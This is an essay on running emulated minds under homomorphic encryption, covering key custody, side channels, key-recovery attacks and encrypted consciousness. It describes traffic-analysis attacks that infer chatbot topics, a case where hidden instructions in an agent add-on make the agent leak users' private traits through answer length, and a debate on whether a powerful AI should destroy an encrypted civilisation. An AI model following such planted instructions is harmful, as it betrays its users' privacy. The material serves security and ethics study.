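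*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) explains that only the signer needs a quantum computer. The mind and its controller could therefore run on ordinary machines. Huang and Vaikuntanathan reduced the size of the signing key from the fourth power of the security level to its square. At a security level of 128, this shrinks the key from 268 million qubits (quantum bits) to about 16,000, ignoring constant factors. They didn't try to optimise the running time, because indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is the main obstacle.

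No quantum scheme can protect a mind from an attacker with a good enough quantum computer. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) explains that the attacker can run the program without disturbing its quantum state, read an output that was certain to appear, and then reverse every operation. This restores the secret, so the attacker can use it again on another input. The attack works even if we assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

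The proof leaves some exceptions. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* looks for weaker guarantees possible when a program's output is partly random. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) reports an experiment with single photons in which the programs sometimes gave wrong answers. Neither exception suits a program that must compute a person's next state exactly.

But the attack needs nearly perfect hardware. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC_0 Adversaries* (2025) points out that if the backward run is noisy, the attacker can't recover the program. To attack Christiano's original design, someone would have to hold the whole mind in superposition, which would take about 8 quadrillion qubits for a one-petabyte emulation. Christiano expects such machines to exist eventually. The design with a small controller may be vulnerable much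 sooner, because an attacker could run the brain simulation on ordinary computers and only the controller in superposition.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggests a method that needs no special hardware in the host's building. The mind would regularly post its name and a hash of its state to a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together and that is hard to fake. It would refuse to continue until many more entries had been added, and it would stop if it saw too many posts from other versions of itself. The dates in the record would also show how fast the host was running the mind. This method limits how many different histories the host can run, but it doesn't prevent the host from repeating the same history exactly, and an attacker with enough computing power could build a false record.

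### Stopping the mind altogether

All these protections halt the mind when they detect something wrong, so the host can stop it by changing one bit of its signed state. The host can also stop it by deleting the file or switching off the machine.

Spare copies of the encrypted state protect against damage to the file. A mind could leave its latest state with several hosts at little risk of the copies diverging, because the counter prevents two versions from receiving different inputs. But every copy depends on the same counter. If a host destroyed the chip, none of the copies could continue, because nobody could produce the signature they need. Five outsiders could share the counting instead, with any three able to sign, so the mind would survive the loss of two.

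The quantum version is more fragile because nobody can back up a secret that can't be copied. If the quantum computer failed between steps, the mind could not accept another input, even if its whole state were safe on disk. The mind could guard against this by authorising a second copy with its own secret and leaving that copy paused on another host. It would then have to trust that host to keep the copy paused.

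## What inputs, outputs and timing still reveal

An encrypted mind needs decryption only for its outputs, such as a letter or a command to a robot arm, and something outside the encryption has to do the decrypting. Under plain FHE, the same secret key decrypts both the letter and the mind's memories, so whoever can decrypt the letter can read the whole mind.

### Who keeps the key

A mind running under encryption could store its own key, but couldn't use it to make its words readable outside the encryption. A large CKKS key is a list of 65,536 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and takes up only about 13 kilobytes. But anything the mind computes with the key stays encrypted. In the small cipher from the section on FHE, the key is 7, and decrypting (123, 62) means subtracting 7 × 123 from 62. A mind that remembered the 7 could do this calculation, but the host computes the mind's thoughts as ciphertexts,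 so the answer would be another ciphertext, much as in bootstrapping. The key could decrypt the mind's words for outsiders only if it left the encryption, and then the host would have it. A visitor might also persuade the mind to recite the key.

Someone or something else must therefore keep the key. A sister with a laptop would be the cheapest choice, and she might notice a suspicious request that a machine would miss. But someone could bribe or threaten her for the key, or a court could order her to hand it over. If she died without leaving a copy, the mind could keep running, but nobody could decrypt its outputs.

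A sealed device in the sister's house could do the same job without letting her see the key. It would resemble a TEE, but the host would have no physical access to it, so it could not attach a recorder like the one in TEE.fail. But the device could break, and each spare is another place to steal the key from. A committee using threshold decryption can keep working if a member is dishonest or missing, but it delays each message and its members might collude.

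The obfuscated controller in *Secure homes for digital people* would need no human keeper, but it is far from practical. Programmers who found a bug also could not open the controller to fix it. If it accepted updates, whoever signs them could replace it with a version that prints the key.

Any key holder, like a threshold committee, needs proof that what it decrypts is an outgoing message. The mind can also encrypt each message to its recipient inside the homomorphic computation. An honest key holder who removes the FHE layer then sees only ordinary ciphertext, but a dishonest one can still decrypt the mind's state instead.

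Changing the key every year gives limited protection, because one stolen key can expose all the earlier ones. To move the mind from an old key to a new one, the host needs the old key encrypted under the new one. If the host saves these encrypted keys, anyone who later steals a key can decrypt the one before it, then the one before that, back to the start of the mind's life.

### Surroundings the host cannot see

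Suppose the host runs the mind under FHE but simulates the mind's house and garden in plaintext. To draw each frame, the host has to know which way the mind has turned its head, so a key holder must decrypt the mind's movements about 2 million times a day at 24 frames a second. The host would learn everything the mind looked at, wrote down or said aloud, and could infer much of what it was thinking.

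The home therefore has to run under the same encryption as the brain. The program that draws it can be public, but the layout of the rooms, the contents of the drawers and the position of the mind's body must be encrypted. The seed for any random numbers must be encrypted too, or the host could predict, for example, every shuffle of the mind's playing cards.

Encrypting the home need not add much to the cost. Christiano thinks a home could use teraflops of computing and still need little compared with a humanlike mind. At an overhead of 10,000, one teraflop becomes 10^16 operations a second. That would take ten H100s at peak speed, which would rent for about $175,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Under Carlsmith's estimate, the brain would need 10,000 H100s at the same overhead. This comparison slightly understates the home's computing needs, because graphics programs save a lot of work by not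 drawing what is out of sight, and an encrypted one would have to draw it anyway.

Material from outside is harder to hide. If the mind requests a web page about a disease, the host sees the request. The mind could keep a whole encyclopaedia in its own encrypted data, or use private information retrieval, in which a server answers an encrypted request without revealing to its owner which page it supplied. In the simplest versions, the server must process every page it holds for each request. If the mind visits a virtual world on somebody else's server, that server's owner gets a record of everything the mind does there.

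### Steady work and its price

A fixed FHE program does the same operations in the same order on any data, so the host learns nothing by timing it. Ordinary AI systems do leak information through their running time. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) sorted the usual ways of speeding up a language model by whether they create this leak. Lower-precision arithmetic and training a small model to imitate a large one are safe because they save the same time on every input. Skipping layers on easy words is unsafe because the time saved depends on the input.

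Speculative decoding also leaks information through timing. A small model drafts several words and a large one checks them all at once, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr note that this can double a model's speed. An encrypted mind could still use speedups that save the same amount of time on every input, but it would have to give up those that depend on the input or let its host see which thoughts were predictable.

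A brain would lose more than a factor of two, because an encrypted simulation can't skip idle neurons. If neurons fire once a second on average, only about one in a thousand fires in any millisecond, so a plaintext simulation that handled only those neurons' signals could do roughly a thousandth of the work on connections. This loss would come on top of the ten-thousandfold overhead of encrypted language models, most of which use nearly all their connections for every word even without encryption.

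One compromise is to reveal a little activity and pad the rest. Yang and Liu measured how much this leaks in their encrypted DNA system, where a trusted client keeps the key. Their model has 24 layers, each with 8 groups of connections called experts, and every token uses only two experts per layer. The machine that hands out the encrypted work can count the tokens sent to each expert. From these 192 counts, a simple classifier correctly identified the DNA's source among 16 groups of organisms 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

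Adding dummy tokens until all the experts in a layer had the same number cut this to 8.9% and used 38% more token slots. Hiding the counts completely took 2.71 times as many slots. By analogy, a host that saw only how many neurons were active in each brain region might learn to tell fear from concentration, and moderate padding might hide most of the difference. But over a lifetime the host would have far more data to compare than one stretch of DNA provides, and Yang and Liu found that longer sequences leaked more.

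### Fetching a memory without showing which one

A mind with a petabyte of memories would ideally fetch only the one it needs. But if the host sees it fetch the same disk block every year on 3 May, the host can guess that the block relates to an anniversary, even though it can't read the contents. Oblivious RAM, which Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky developed in the 1980s and 1990s, solves this by continually moving the data so that each request looks random.

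A popular version, Path ORAM, arranges storage as a tree. Picture one bucket at the top, two below it, then four, then eight at the bottom, numbered 1 to 8. The system assigns each memory at random to a numbered bottom bucket and keeps it somewhere on the path from the top to that bucket. To recall a memory of a dog that belongs to bucket 5, the system does the following:

1. It fetches all four buckets on the path from the top to bucket 5.
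2. It takes out the dog and secretly assigns it a new random number, say 2.
3. It encrypts everything afresh and writes the path back, with each memory as low down as its own number allows.

The next time the mind thinks of the dog, the host will see a request for path 2, but it cannot tell this from a request for some other memory.

One petabyte in 4-kilobyte blocks makes about 250 billion blocks, so the tree would have around 39 levels. With four blocks in each bucket, recalling one block means reading and rewriting 156, or about 1.2 megabytes of traffic, which is far less than going through the whole petabyte. The system also has to look up the dog's current number in a list too large to search openly, which it can store in a smaller tree of the same kind. In 2018, Kasper Green Larsen and Jesper Buus Nielsen proved that the traffic must grow somewhat with the size of the memory when the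 host only stores data.

Oblivious RAM is hard to combine with FHE because the host needs to know which path to fetch, but FHE encrypts the path number. Something with the key must decrypt that number every time the mind retrieves a memory. Christiano mentions in passing that an obfuscated controller could provide secure memory in much this way. If a committee spread across several continents held the key, each fetch might take a tenth of a second or more. The mind would also have to make the same number of fetches at every step, using dummy requests when it needed fewer, or the host could see when it was retrieving memories.

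### What the post gives away

Once a message leaves the keeper, it's ordinary encrypted traffic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that common internet encryption only adds a constant to a message's length. A host that forwards the message can see how long it is, when it leaves and where it goes.

Packet sizes can reveal what a chatbot says even when its answers are encrypted, because it sends them a word or so at a time. Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from the size of each packet, then had a language model write sentences that fitted those lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

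Carlini and Nasr used only the time between packets, not their sizes. They ran open language models with various shortcuts to speed them up, recorded about 100 answers to each of two questions, and fitted a statistical model to the timings. They could then almost always tell which of the two questions a user had asked. When they identified a conversation as being about a broader topic, such as medical advice or programming, they were right more than 90% of the time. Against ChatGPT and Claude, they could only tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. This attack would fail against a mind whose every step took equally long, but the host could still learn something from a long hesitation by counting the steps between a friend's question and the mind's answer.

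McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 commercial models. They asked each one 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, among 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the target topic from the sizes and timings of the encrypted traffic. On a measure where 100% is perfect and guessing scores around 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. Sizes were more useful than timings for most models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the score was 98.6% using sizes alone and 76.7% using timings alone.

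They also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, a spy could catch at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms, for the same number of models. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test, so the absence of false alarms is less certain than it sounds.

More recently, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models, covering six kinds of request, such as summarising and mathematics. From the encrypted replies alone, a classifier identified the kind of request 67.4% of the time for prompts it had never seen, against 16.7% by chance. (Their headline figure is 76.7%.)

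In another experiment, teams of two to five AI agents worked on ten kinds of task. An eavesdropper who watched one agent's exchanges with its language model identified the team's task 66.5% of the time when all the agents talked to one another, and 78% of the time when they worked through a central planner. A classifier that saw all the agents' traffic but no message sizes was right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Making all messages the same length would therefore still leave a good deal of information in their timing.

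All these attackers had a list of possible answers and labelled examples from the same systems. A host would find it harder to get labelled examples of one particular mind, but it could send the mind messages and record how it replied. It would also have decades of traffic. In one of McDonald and Bar Or's tests, the attack kept improving as the training data grew towards 121,111 conversations. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attacker who infers personal details about someone from which AI agents they use over time. A host could make similar inferences from a mind's correspondents, since it needs to know where to send the messages.

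### Hiding the post

As a partial defence, OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, the added text lowered one classifier's median score against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8% on OpenAI's own service, though batching worked much better for most other models. Mixing in fake packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic.

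McDonald and Bar Or describe sending equal-sized packets at a fixed rate as strong protection, but too slow and wasteful for chatbots. These drawbacks would matter less for a digital mind. If it sent exactly 4 kilobytes for every second of its experience, whether or not it had anything to say, it would send about 350 megabytes a day, which would cost very little compared with running the mind. The keeper would have to decrypt all 86,400 packets, most of them empty, and a trusted relay would have to forward the real ones so that the host could not see who received them. Live video would need a much higher rate at all times, even while the mind slept.

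Fixed-rate traffic also prevents a deliberate kind of leak. *SkillWatermark* (2026) shows how hidden instructions in an add-on for an AI agent can make the agent signal private facts to somebody watching its encrypted traffic. In one example, the agent gives shorter answers if the user's words suggest old age, so the watcher sees less traffic. The previous section described an examiner program that a host might run inside the encryption, whose findings the host could not read. If the examiner could make the mind's next letter long for yes and short for no, the host could learn the findings from the letters' lengths, one bit at a time.

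### How an answer can reveal the key

Metadata reveal a mind's habits, and a decrypted answer can reveal the secret key even if the answer itself is harmless. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio found this weakness in CKKS and similar schemes. It arises because CKKS decryption returns the message with the encryption noise still in it.

In the small cipher, the ciphertext (123, 62) hides a 2 and decrypts to 201 before rounding. If the keeper rounds this and announces 2, the key stays secret. But if the keeper announces 201, as a CKKS keeper would, the host can subtract it from 62 to get −139, which is 861 modulo 1000. The host then knows that 123 times the key equals 861 modulo 1000, and the only key that fits is 7.

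A real key has thousands of unknown numbers, but each announced result includes the noise. The host can therefore subtract the errors that make learning with errors (LWE) hard, which leaves exact linear equations for the key that it can solve by Gaussian elimination.

The usual defence, noise flooding, adds fresh random error to the result before anyone sees it. If the keeper announced 204 instead of 201, the same calculation would give the host the wrong key, 446. The added error has to be large enough to hide the original error, which makes the answer less precise. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes the security test that designers now aim to pass. The attacker may request decryptions only of honestly computed ciphertexts whose exact results it already knows. CKKS without flooding fails even this limited test, because the decryptions still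 reveal the error, which the attacker can use to work out the key.

Advice on how much noise to add varies enormously. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) follows a guideline under which, at a security level of 128, the added noise is 2^64 times as large as the original error, so every number would need about 64 spare bits to hold it. *HE-OFT* (2026), which describes a system for training a shared model on encrypted data, uses only eight times the noise of a fresh ciphertext, as its software library does in its own tests. With so little noise, a host that obtains many decryptions of the same value can average most of it away. Averaging 6,400 decryptions divides the noise by 80, which would shrink an error of 8 units to a tenth of a unit.

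The noise also has to suit the computation that the host performs. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), the software library OpenFHE includes noise flooding, but research published in 2024 bypassed this defence when its settings suited one computation and the host ran another. A malicious host would run a different computation deliberately unless it had to prove what it had run. Even with an honest host, a mind's designer would face the problem of predicting the largest error that could build up over the mind's lifetime.

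Text largely avoids the difficulty because letters are encoded as whole numbers, so a single trusted keeper can round the output and publish only the exact result. The keeper should also round the output for speech, video and robot arm movements, even though these tolerate the small errors in the raw numbers. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* explains that schemes that round everything still have a weakness, because attackers can try to force decryption errors and learn about the noise from them.

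### How a refusal can reveal it

A host that can choose what the keeper decrypts has an easier task. If it submits (900, 0) to the keeper of the small cipher, the keeper subtracts 7 × 900 from 0, gets 700 modulo 1000, and reports the message as 7, which is the key. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) demonstrated this kind of attack, using a single decryption request, on the widely used BFV scheme. It advised against using FHE wherever the machine doing the computing might see decrypted results, but a mind that wants to speak openly can't avoid that risk.

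Hiding the results is not enough if the host can see whether the keeper accepts them. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* recovers an entire key from such yes-or-no reactions. The keeper in this attack rejects any result with a number outside the range −1 to 1, which is a sensible check for faults. The host proceeds as follows:

1. It alters the public encryption key to make a ciphertext whose hidden message is the secret key.
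2. It uses public evaluation keys of the kind that bootstrapping needs to put each number of the secret key in a separate slot.
3. It blanks out every slot but one, multiplies that one by 4, and submits the result.
4. If the keeper accepts, the number is 0. If the keeper rejects it, the number is 1 or −1, and a second question settles which.

In 160 trials on standard settings, the attack recovered every key in full. A key of 4,096 numbers took about 6,800 queries and 30 seconds. A key of 65,536 numbers took about 109,000 queries and 142 minutes, with the attacker and the key holder on the same computer. Some systems use keys that are mostly zeros to speed up bootstrapping, and the attack recovers these faster because the host can test many slots at once. With 128 non-zero numbers among 65,536, the host needed 1,801 queries to locate them and could work out their signs by itself.

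Each question looks like a fresh, unrelated ciphertext, so the keeper would not notice a repeated pattern. Noise flooding doesn't help either, because a slot that holds a 4 would need an error of at least 3 to come within the limit of 1, and errors that large would also make the keeper reject honest results.

The paper that introduced the attack recommends that keepers respond in the same way whether or not a result passes, and limit the number of failures they allow for each key. The first measure would be difficult for a mind whose controller halts it when something looks wrong, because the host would almost certainly notice the halt. It is safer to check a proof about the ciphertexts before decrypting anything, because a failure at that point reveals nothing about the key to the host.

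The mind could also give the key away. If the host can encrypt sensory signals for the mind, as the public key in many FHE systems allows, it could put the pair (900, 0) on a card in the mind's field of view and ask what number the card shows. The mind would see a 7 and say so, without knowing that it was reading out its secret key. In CKKS, the host could use the first two steps of the reaction attack to make patches of light brighter or darker according to the numbers in the key. A proof that the host had run the mind correctly would not expose this, because the card is only an unusual input. The controller would have to encrypt all inputs itself, or require proof that the sender knew their contents.

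| Channel | What it reveals | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret key | The whole mind, including saved old states | Split the key among a committee, or hide it in an obfuscated controller | A delay for each message; no practical controller exists |
| Surroundings in plaintext | Everything the mind perceives and does | Run the home under the same encryption | About ten H100s for a one-teraflop home at current overheads |
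| Skipped or shortened work | Which parts of the mind are active | A fixed program, or padding | Perhaps 1,000 times the work for a sparsely active brain; 1.38 to 2.71 times the slots in Yang and Liu's model |
| Memory addresses | Which memories the mind recalls, and when | Oblivious RAM with a fixed number of fetches | About 156 blocks read and rewritten for each one needed, and the keeper's help each time |
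| Message size, timing and destination | Topics, habits and friends | Equal-sized messages at a fixed rate through a trusted relay | About 350 megabytes a day for text; far more for video |
| Unrounded results | The secret key | Round before release, or flood with noise | Lost precision; up to about 64 spare bits per number |
| Reactions to altered ciphertexts | The secret key | Check a proof before decrypting, and limit failures | The cost of proving every computation |
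| Inputs made from the key | The secret key, through the mind's own replies | Let only the controller encrypt inputs, or require proof that the sender knows the contents | Extra work for every input |

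## Whether an encrypted mind is still conscious, and who could check on it

If encryption ended a mind's experiences, it would protect only a record of the person and be worth little to the mind itself. Resch's encrypted brain would come back a year older, with memories of a year that nobody had experienced. Some employers might want encryption to have this effect. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) describes a hypothetical company that encrypts the brain emulations it employs and decrypts only the results, hoping to get the work without anyone having to experience it.

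An early version of the puzzle comes from Andy Drucker, a former student of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks each listener to imagine a computer running an encrypted simulation of the listener's brain, with the only copy of the secret key hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings. The puzzle is whether it would be producing the listener's consciousness.

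### From a conscious computer to a lost key

jessicata thinks it probably would. She assumes that mental states are real, and by these she mainly means beliefs, such as her belief that there is a wall behind her. She also assumes that the physical state of the universe fixes the mental states in it, so two physically identical universes can't contain different minds. Her argument then has four main steps:

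1. A digital computer can be conscious. She relies partly on the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined gradually replacing a brain with a simulation that behaves the same way. If the simulation isn't conscious, the person's experience must fade or vanish at some point, while they go on talking as if nothing had happened.
2. An encrypted computer with the secret key beside it can also be conscious. With the key at hand, encryption hides nothing and works like a virtual machine, a program that imitates one computer on another. The decrypted output might include papers the mind wrote about consciousness, and it would be odd if no consciousness had gone into them.
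3. Moving the key makes no difference. If moving it one centimetre changes nothing, somebody can repeat the move until the key is a light-year away.
4. Destroying the distant key makes no difference, because nothing that happens a light-year away can affect the computer at once. Otherwise the mind's experience would stop when somebody destroyed the key and start again if somebody guessed it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Steps 3 and 4 show only that the key's location doesn't matter, and they can be applied equally well in reverse. Someone who feels sure that the computer in Drucker's story has no experiences could imagine bringing the key back a centimetre at a time and conclude that the mind isn't conscious even with the key beside it.

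The comparison with a virtual machine favours jessicata's view. Anyone who accepts that computers can be conscious already accepts that a mind can survive being translated into machine code and stored at scattered addresses. If they think encryption ends experience, they would need to explain why those changes do not.

### What an observer without the key could find

If FHE is secure, an observer who knew the state of every particle in the computer, but not the key, could not feasibly work out what the mind believed, even with a quantum computer. Yet the mind knows what it believes. jessicata sees three possibilities:

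- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even someone who knew everything real could not efficiently work out the mind's beliefs.
- **Reality exceeds physics in computing power.** Our universe might run on something that can break any code inside it, as we could break the codes of creatures in a simple simulated world.
- **Reality exceeds physics in information.** It might contain facts about high-level patterns, such as minds, as well as facts about particles.

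She finds the first possibility the least intuitive and favours the other two, either of which would contradict strict physicalism, the view that physical facts are the only facts. J Bostock, a commenter, finds the first the most intuitive and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should let someone compute its contents efficiently.

Bostock's reply seems right. The product of two huge primes determines what those primes are, and they are still part of arithmetic even though there may be no quick way to find them. A physicalist can likewise hold that the physical facts determine the mental ones even if there is no quick way to work them out. The trilemma depends on the further premise that every experience must exist somewhere in an easily readable form. A mind deciding whether to accept encryption can set the trilemma aside, because only the four steps bear on whether its experiences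 would continue.

Under FHE, the ciphertexts and evaluation keys together determine the mind's state, though finding it would take too long. But with additive secret sharing, one host's shares are consistent with every possible state. If two hosts run a mind this way, it must belong to both machines together, including the messages between them, rather than to either one alone.

### One ciphertext, two minds

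In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Anna Wegloop and Peter Vach use a toy cipher to argue that no simulation can reproduce a particular person's experience. The cipher's key is a prime number. The user encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a multiple of the key, and decrypts the result by dividing it by the key and keeping the remainder. Wegloop and Vach acknowledge that the cipher may not be secure.

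The number 10 therefore decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5, while 16 decrypts to 1 with both. If a host multiplies them, the product, 160, decrypts to 1 with the key 3 and to 0 with the key 5. Both answers are correct, since 1 × 1 is 1 and 0 × 1 is 0.

By choosing the numbers carefully, somebody can make one ciphertext that hides two different videos. One key reveals a person asking "What is your name?" and the other reveals a cat playing with yarn. The host feeds this ciphertext to an encrypted simulation of a human being. Wegloop and Vach then reason as follows:

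1. Suppose that a simulation that behaves exactly like a person has the same experiences as that person.
2. The encrypted run must then produce the experience of hearing the question, because one key decrypts its output to the person's response to the question.
3. It must also produce the experience of watching the cat, because the other key decrypts the same output to the person's response to the cat.
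4. These are different experiences, but there was only one run, so the supposition is false.

If the experience depended on which video the ciphertext came from, nobody could say which experience to expect when a random number generator produced the same ciphertext. Wegloop and Vach allow that simulations may have experiences of some kind, but think these would not generally resemble those of the people they simulate.

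The contradiction disappears if the run produces both experiences. The toy cipher gives a good reason to think it would, because each number has two remainders and each multiplication acts on both, so the host is running two simulations on one machine. Wegloop and Vach object that this reply would put minds almost everywhere. They calculate that in a shaken box with enough sand, somebody could find grains whose positions encode the simulation's input at one moment and its output at a later one.

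However, that person would be choosing the grains to fit an answer they already knew. The same grains would almost certainly give the wrong output for a different input, whereas an encrypted simulation gives the right output for any input under the same key. jessicata mentions that Chalmers and Jeff Buechner have proposed ways to rule out such far-fetched interpretations, based on causation and computational difficulty.

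A securely encrypted mind is very unlikely to contain a second one unless someone builds it in on purpose. A large CKKS key contains about 104,000 bits of information, so there are at most 2^104,000 ways to decrypt a state. A one-petabyte state has 8 million billion bits. Suppose that wrong keys give random results and that only a million of those bits must have particular values for the state to be a working brain. The chance that any wrong key reveals one is then less than 1 in 2^800,000. Today's schemes also multiply ciphertexts using evaluation keys made from one secret key, so decrypting the result with any other key would give noise.

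### Does the mind's structure survive?

Some people think a digital mind is conscious because of how its parts affect one another. Encryption preserves these relationships among the hidden values. If one neuron makes another fire, the second neuron's ciphertext is computed from the first's, and changing the value hidden in the first would change the value hidden in the second. But the neurons no longer correspond to separate physical parts, because one ciphertext may hold thousands of neurons' signals and many different ciphertexts can represent the same signal.

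Bostock suggests that an observer who could find a brain's causal structure in plaintext might also find it in encrypted form. jessicata answers that the search would be computationally hard. Both may be partly right, since a structure can exist even if no one can find it.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this difficulty matters to the mind itself. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, proposes a mathematical theory for determining which computations the physical universe carries out. Kosoy applies it to a case from Daniel Gottesman, described in Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public encryption key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload and has it read the emails inside the encryption. If the encrypted Alice is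 conscious, she can read the emails, but getting their contents out would take exponentially long.

Kosoy argues in a comment that Alice would see nothing. On Kosoy's theory, the universe runs Alice's program only if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs, and Alice's own knowledge determines what would have been different. Without the secret key, Alice can't predict which ciphertexts would go with which of her actions. Given what she knows, the computer's state is more or less random, so her program isn't running. Kosoy allows that Alice might have experiences if she knew the key.

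This argument is an informal sketch, and it's hard to believe because it implies that Alice could lose all experience by forgetting a 13-kilobyte key, even if she behaved exactly as before. But anyone who takes the argument seriously has a reason to let an encrypted mind remember its own key, despite the risk that a visitor persuades it to recite the key.

Aaronson explores another possibility, without claiming that it is true: a conscious system may have to irreversibly amplify tiny physical fluctuations into lasting records, in a way that no clean digital description can capture. On this view, an encrypted brain simulation might not be conscious, because the fluctuations would not be encrypted. An unencrypted simulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious either, because a clean digital description captures what the computer does.

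| View | Premise that carries it | Encrypted mind | Unencrypted digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| jessicata | Encryption with the key nearby is like a virtual machine | Probably conscious | Can be conscious |
| Wegloop and Vach | One run can't produce two different experiences | Any experiences generally differ from the person's | The same |
| Kosoy | A program runs only if the mind's own knowledge links its outputs to physical events | Not conscious, unless perhaps it knows the key | Can be conscious |
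| Aaronson, tentatively | Consciousness needs irreversible physical amplification | Not conscious | Not conscious on an ordinary computer |

Of these views, only Kosoy's would give a mind already running on a computer reason to fear that encryption would end its experiences.

Encryption might also create extra experiences, because the host has to compute both sides of every decision. Suppose a program would give a mind either a quiet evening or a nightmare, depending on an encrypted choice. If computing an experience is enough to produce it, somebody would live through the nightmare even when the program discarded the result. Designers could reduce this danger by having the program choose only between small values, such as whether one neuron fires, rather than between whole stretches of experience.

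### Abuse that nobody outside can see

Rogaway (2015) writes that cryptography "rearranges power", because it determines who can do what. FHE moves the power to read a mind from the host to the key holder. If a customer tormented a plaintext mind on a rented server, the data centre's staff might notice, or the police could search the machine. With an encrypted mind, both would find only random-looking numbers. Abusers who own their hardware can already hide what they do by keeping it in a locked room, so encryption would mainly help abusers who rent.

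Christiano's home has no human key holder, but it creates a similar problem. The home protects its occupant from outsiders, and the occupant can make companions inside it. If those companions have minds, the occupant could mistreat them where nobody else can see, and the home would not protect them.

Commenters on *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted* debate what a powerful AI should do if it finds a whole civilisation running under FHE with no keys left. One commenter would destroy it and use the hardware for unencrypted minds, which could be more numerous and better off. They also argue that secrecy is evidence of wrongdoing. Civilisations that treat their members well could prove it, so those that offer no proof are worse on average. The best of those then have a reason to offer proof too, and so on until only the civilisations that treat their members worst stay hidden.

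The argument is weaker for a single mind. It works only if proofs take little enough computation that failing to provide one is suspicious, and proving that a host ran an encrypted mind correctly takes far too much today. The mind may also have no say in whether anyone provides a proof. If a key holder refuses inspection, destroying the mind would punish the possible victim.

Others in the discussion give more weight to the wishes of those inside. One commenter says that a civilisation would probably encrypt itself for defence and should be left alone unless there is a state of war. They warn that if we could justify killing beings because their lives might contain more pain than pleasure, we could justify ending almost all life, including ours. The post's author also values self-determination highly, but would override it to stop extreme suffering, especially when a society oppresses some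 of its own members.

An inspector could also send an encrypted copy of themselves into the hidden world, much as a host might run an examiner alongside a mind. The copy could relieve suffering there, but it would have complete power over everyone inside, and nobody outside could see how it used that power.

### Proving that a mind is well without reading it

It may be possible to check one agreed fact about a mind while keeping everything else secret. A check could work like this:

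1. An inspector and the key holder agree on a public test, such as whether the mind's pain signals stayed below a set limit all day. The test returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
2. The host runs the test on the encrypted record of the mind's day and proves that it used the right test and the right record.
3. The key holder decrypts the result and proves that they have reported it honestly.

The last step needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the encrypted result in the small cipher with key 7 is (456, 290), which decrypts to 98 and so represents 1. Publishing 98 could reveal the key, so the key holder would instead prove that the mind's secret key decrypts this pair to a number within 50 of 100.

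There is no agreed test for the wellbeing of a digital mind, and a key holder could alter a mind to pass whichever test the inspector chose. The key holder could also mistreat an unregistered copy, which the proof would not cover. If Wegloop and Vach are right, even a pass by an unaltered mind would reveal little about what it felt. They still advise that it may sometimes be best to treat a simulation as if it had the experiences a human would have in its situation, because their argument may contain a mistake.

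An inspector could avoid some of these problems by checking whether a mind's rights are respected instead of how it feels. The host could prove that it ran the mind's own program without edits, and that this program lets the mind refuse inputs and ask to stop. The mind could also send the inspector one bit each day, 0 if all was well and 1 if it wanted help. The inspector could act on a request without a theory of consciousness. Over a century, the daily bits would reveal only about 4.6 kilobytes.

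The daily signal would be worthless if somebody had altered the mind beforehand so that it never asked for help. The mind would therefore have to let at least one outside inspector read it once, before encryption, to check for such changes. The inspector would then sign the encrypted starting state so that nobody could later substitute another.
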